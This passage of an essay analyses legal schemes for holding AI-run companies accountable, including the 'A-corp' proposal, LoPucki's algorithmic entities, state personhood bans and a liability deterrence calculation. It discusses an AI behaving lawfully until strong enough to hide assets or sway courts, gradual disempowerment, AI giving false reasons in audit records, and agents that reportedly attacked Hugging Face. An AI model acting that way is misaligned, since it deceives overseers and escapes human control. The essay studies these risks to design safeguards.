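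The law could try to influence the AI directly. An agent pursuing a goal will avoid a harmful shortcut if the penalty would set that goal back by more than the shortcut would advance it. The agent only has to anticipate the penalty and take it into account when planning, which doesn't require consciousness or fear.

The penalty also has to fall on the right agent. If a court fines one copy of an AI for what another copy did, and the two have different goals, the guilty copy loses nothing. A person keeps the same body from the crime to the trial, but an AI's goals aren't tied to a particular computer or even to one model. Copies of a model can receive conflicting instructions, and different models can work together on the same goal. So the law needs a lasting unit to hold responsible, one with consistent goals and something to lose.

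Arbel and colleagues propose to create this unit with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it is a legal person. AI systems run it, but identifiable humans must own it, and the owners are responsible for harms they could reasonably have prevented.

Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, which works much like a company seal. The owner gives it to an AI manager, which can pass limited powers on to other agents. For example, the manager might let one agent spend up to $1,000 on advertising and another sign contracts with suppliers. If an agent acts without the certificate, its action doesn't legally count as the A-corp's.

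The certificate links each act to an owner, but it doesn't ensure that the agents inside an A-corp share a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents' goals to align without outside enforcement, because agents need resources and the A-corp holds them. If a manager building a shipping business gives full control of the bank account to an agent that cares only about winning chess tournaments, the agent will spend the money on computers for chess. A sensible manager will therefore share control only with agents that share its goal, and A-corps with careless managers will run out of money. The A-corps that survive should each have a fairly consistent goal, so a fine on the company would set back every agent that controls it.

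This design answers one of Brakel's objections, since a fine can matter to an AI that needs the money. Unlike Milei's proposal, which made human shareholders optional, it requires an A-corp to have human owners.

### What could defeat an A-corp

An AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to ignore the law. Writers on AI risk call this a treacherous turn, and Arbel and colleagues include it among the objections they discuss. Fines deter an agent only while a court can collect them. An A-corp that grows rich by obeying the law may eventually be able to hide its assets or influence the court, so fines would stop deterring it when people most needed them to.

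Another objection they discuss is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described. If A-corps are better at business than their human competitors, they will own more and more of the economy without breaking any law, and even their human owners might stop understanding what they own.

The same mechanism that makes A-corps easy to deter could make them more dangerous. Divided A-corps would lose money, so competition would favour those whose agents all pursue the same goal with all their resources. If internal divisions have kept ordinary companies from doing more harm, as Grace suggested, A-corps may lack that protection. Such a company would do more harm than an ordinary one unless its goal was acceptable or the fines were large enough to deter it.

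Some agents may not need an A-corp. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, in the most notorious incident of 2026, had no bank account, signed no contracts and used computers that somebody else was paying for. An agent that exists for an hour to pass a test has no incentive to avoid a fine that a court might impose next year. The proposal works best for agents with long-term plans that depend on property, which are probably the most worrying ones in business.

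Arbel and colleagues also don't think enough companies would adopt the form voluntarily, and they consider legal mandates. A mandate would have to reach people who run agents from abroad or in secret, and they have the most to gain from avoiding it.

### LoPucki's warning and the American bans

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Arbel and colleagues want AI to have a legal identity so that courts have something to punish, but LoPucki feared it would hide the AI. People who deal with a company usually see a name, a registration number and a bank account, so they may never find out that no human controls it.

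LoPucki built on an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that American law already allows this. Someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. Many state laws dissolve such a company after a period without members, often ninety days, but Bayern argued that a well-drafted agreement or a suitable chain of companies could prevent this.

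LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over human-run companies is greatest where people fear prison. He also thought governments would struggle to stop them. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and jurisdictions compete for registration fees. If one jurisdiction bans algorithmic entities, they can quickly move their registration to another that accepts them. Milei's hope of making Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam is an example of this kind of competition.

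Both accounts can be right, because they concern different kinds of identity. A registered name by itself can hide a criminal well, but a name tied to a known human owner, with a certificate on every transaction, is much less useful for that. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger against Milei's original proposal than against A-corps, though it also suggests that an A-corp might fail if it names a false owner in a country that doesn't check.

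Several American states have banned AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals and features of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred public bodies from recognising AI as one. Such bans have popular support. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

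These laws would prevent a court from treating a chatbot as a legal person, but they don't clearly prevent a company, which already is one, from doing whatever a chatbot decides. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also have barred AI from serving as a company's director or manager. Arbel and colleagues cite an older Delaware rule that requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But that rule doesn't cover limited liability companies, which need no board, and it doesn't stop human directors from approving whatever an AI recommends.

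### Which corporate controls would still work?

Governments and investors have restrained companies with several tools, and each depends on the company having something that the tool can act on.

| Tool | What it acts on | Would an AI-run company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter renewal | The need for permission to continue | Only if the law gives it a licence that expires |
| Audit | Records, and somebody who must produce them | Yes to records, but perhaps nobody to produce them |
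| Liability | Assets, and somebody who minds losing them | Yes to assets, but the AI may not mind |
| Dissolution | The company's legal existence | Yes, but the AI could outlast the company |
| Prison | A person's freedom | Only if a human is answerable |

**Charter renewal** has largely disappeared for ordinary companies, which now last until somebody closes them, but it would be easy to bring back for AI-run ones. A government could issue the digital certificate for six months at a time and refuse to renew it if the company behaved badly. The VOC's first charter ran for 21 years, which is far too long for a system that might change completely within a year. An expiry date isn't enough, though, if the government needs the company, as the States General needed the VOC for its war. A government that depends on AI-run companies for taxes would be in a similar position, so its power to refuse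 renewal is most credible while such companies are few and small.

**Audit** should in some ways work better than it did in Amsterdam, where the directors took the books away. An AI-run company could immediately send an outside party a copy of every instruction and payment, so that nobody could remove the records later. Minutouno's *Del código al daño real* lists real-time audits and traceable decisions among the safeguards that the Argentine bill lacks. The difficulty is understanding the records. An auditor can see that the AI paid a supplier twice the usual price, but the reason the AI recorded may not be the real one. An auditor also needs somebody to question and, if necessary, threaten with a penalty for lying.

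**Liability** depends heavily on how much the company owns. Suppose it has assets A, and an illegal plan would earn it G. With probability p a court finds out and takes everything, because the damage is far greater than the company's assets. If the company cares only about its expected assets, it will obey the law when

(1 − p)(A + G) < A, which means A > G(1 − p)/p

If the plan earns $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 30%, the company needs about $117,000 in assets for the threat of losing everything to deter it. A company with $100,000 can expect to end up with 0.7 × $150,000 = $105,000 if it goes ahead, so it gains by breaking the law. A company with $1 million can expect to end up with only $735,000, so it obeys. If the plan does $10 million in damage, the smaller company's victims can recover at most $150,000, or 1.5% of their losses.

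This partly supports Harari as well as Arbel and colleagues. A company on the edge of bankruptcy has almost nothing to lose, so fines can't deter it, as Harari feared. Fines can deter a company with plenty of assets, even if nobody goes to prison. But an owner could split the $1 million company into ten companies with $100,000 each, and the crime would be worthwhile for every one of them. Human owners can already do this, but they may hesitate because a court can sometimes hold them personally liable for fraud.

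A minimum level of assets would help, and so would compulsory insurance, which Minutouno also lists as missing from the bill. An insurer that expected a 30% chance of a $10 million claim would charge at least $3 million, far more than the plan could earn. Insurance works only if the insurer can tell which companies are likely to cause harm, which is hard without a record of how AI-run companies behave.

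Dissolution is the most severe penalty for a company, and it changes the most when AI is in charge. Closing an AI-run company takes away its property and contracts, but the model that ran it can start managing another the same day. Courts face this problem with human directors too, and in some countries they can ban a director from running any company for several years. A similar ban on a model would have to cover its copies, and someone would have to decide whether an updated version counts as the same model. The ban would also close every honest company that relied on that model.
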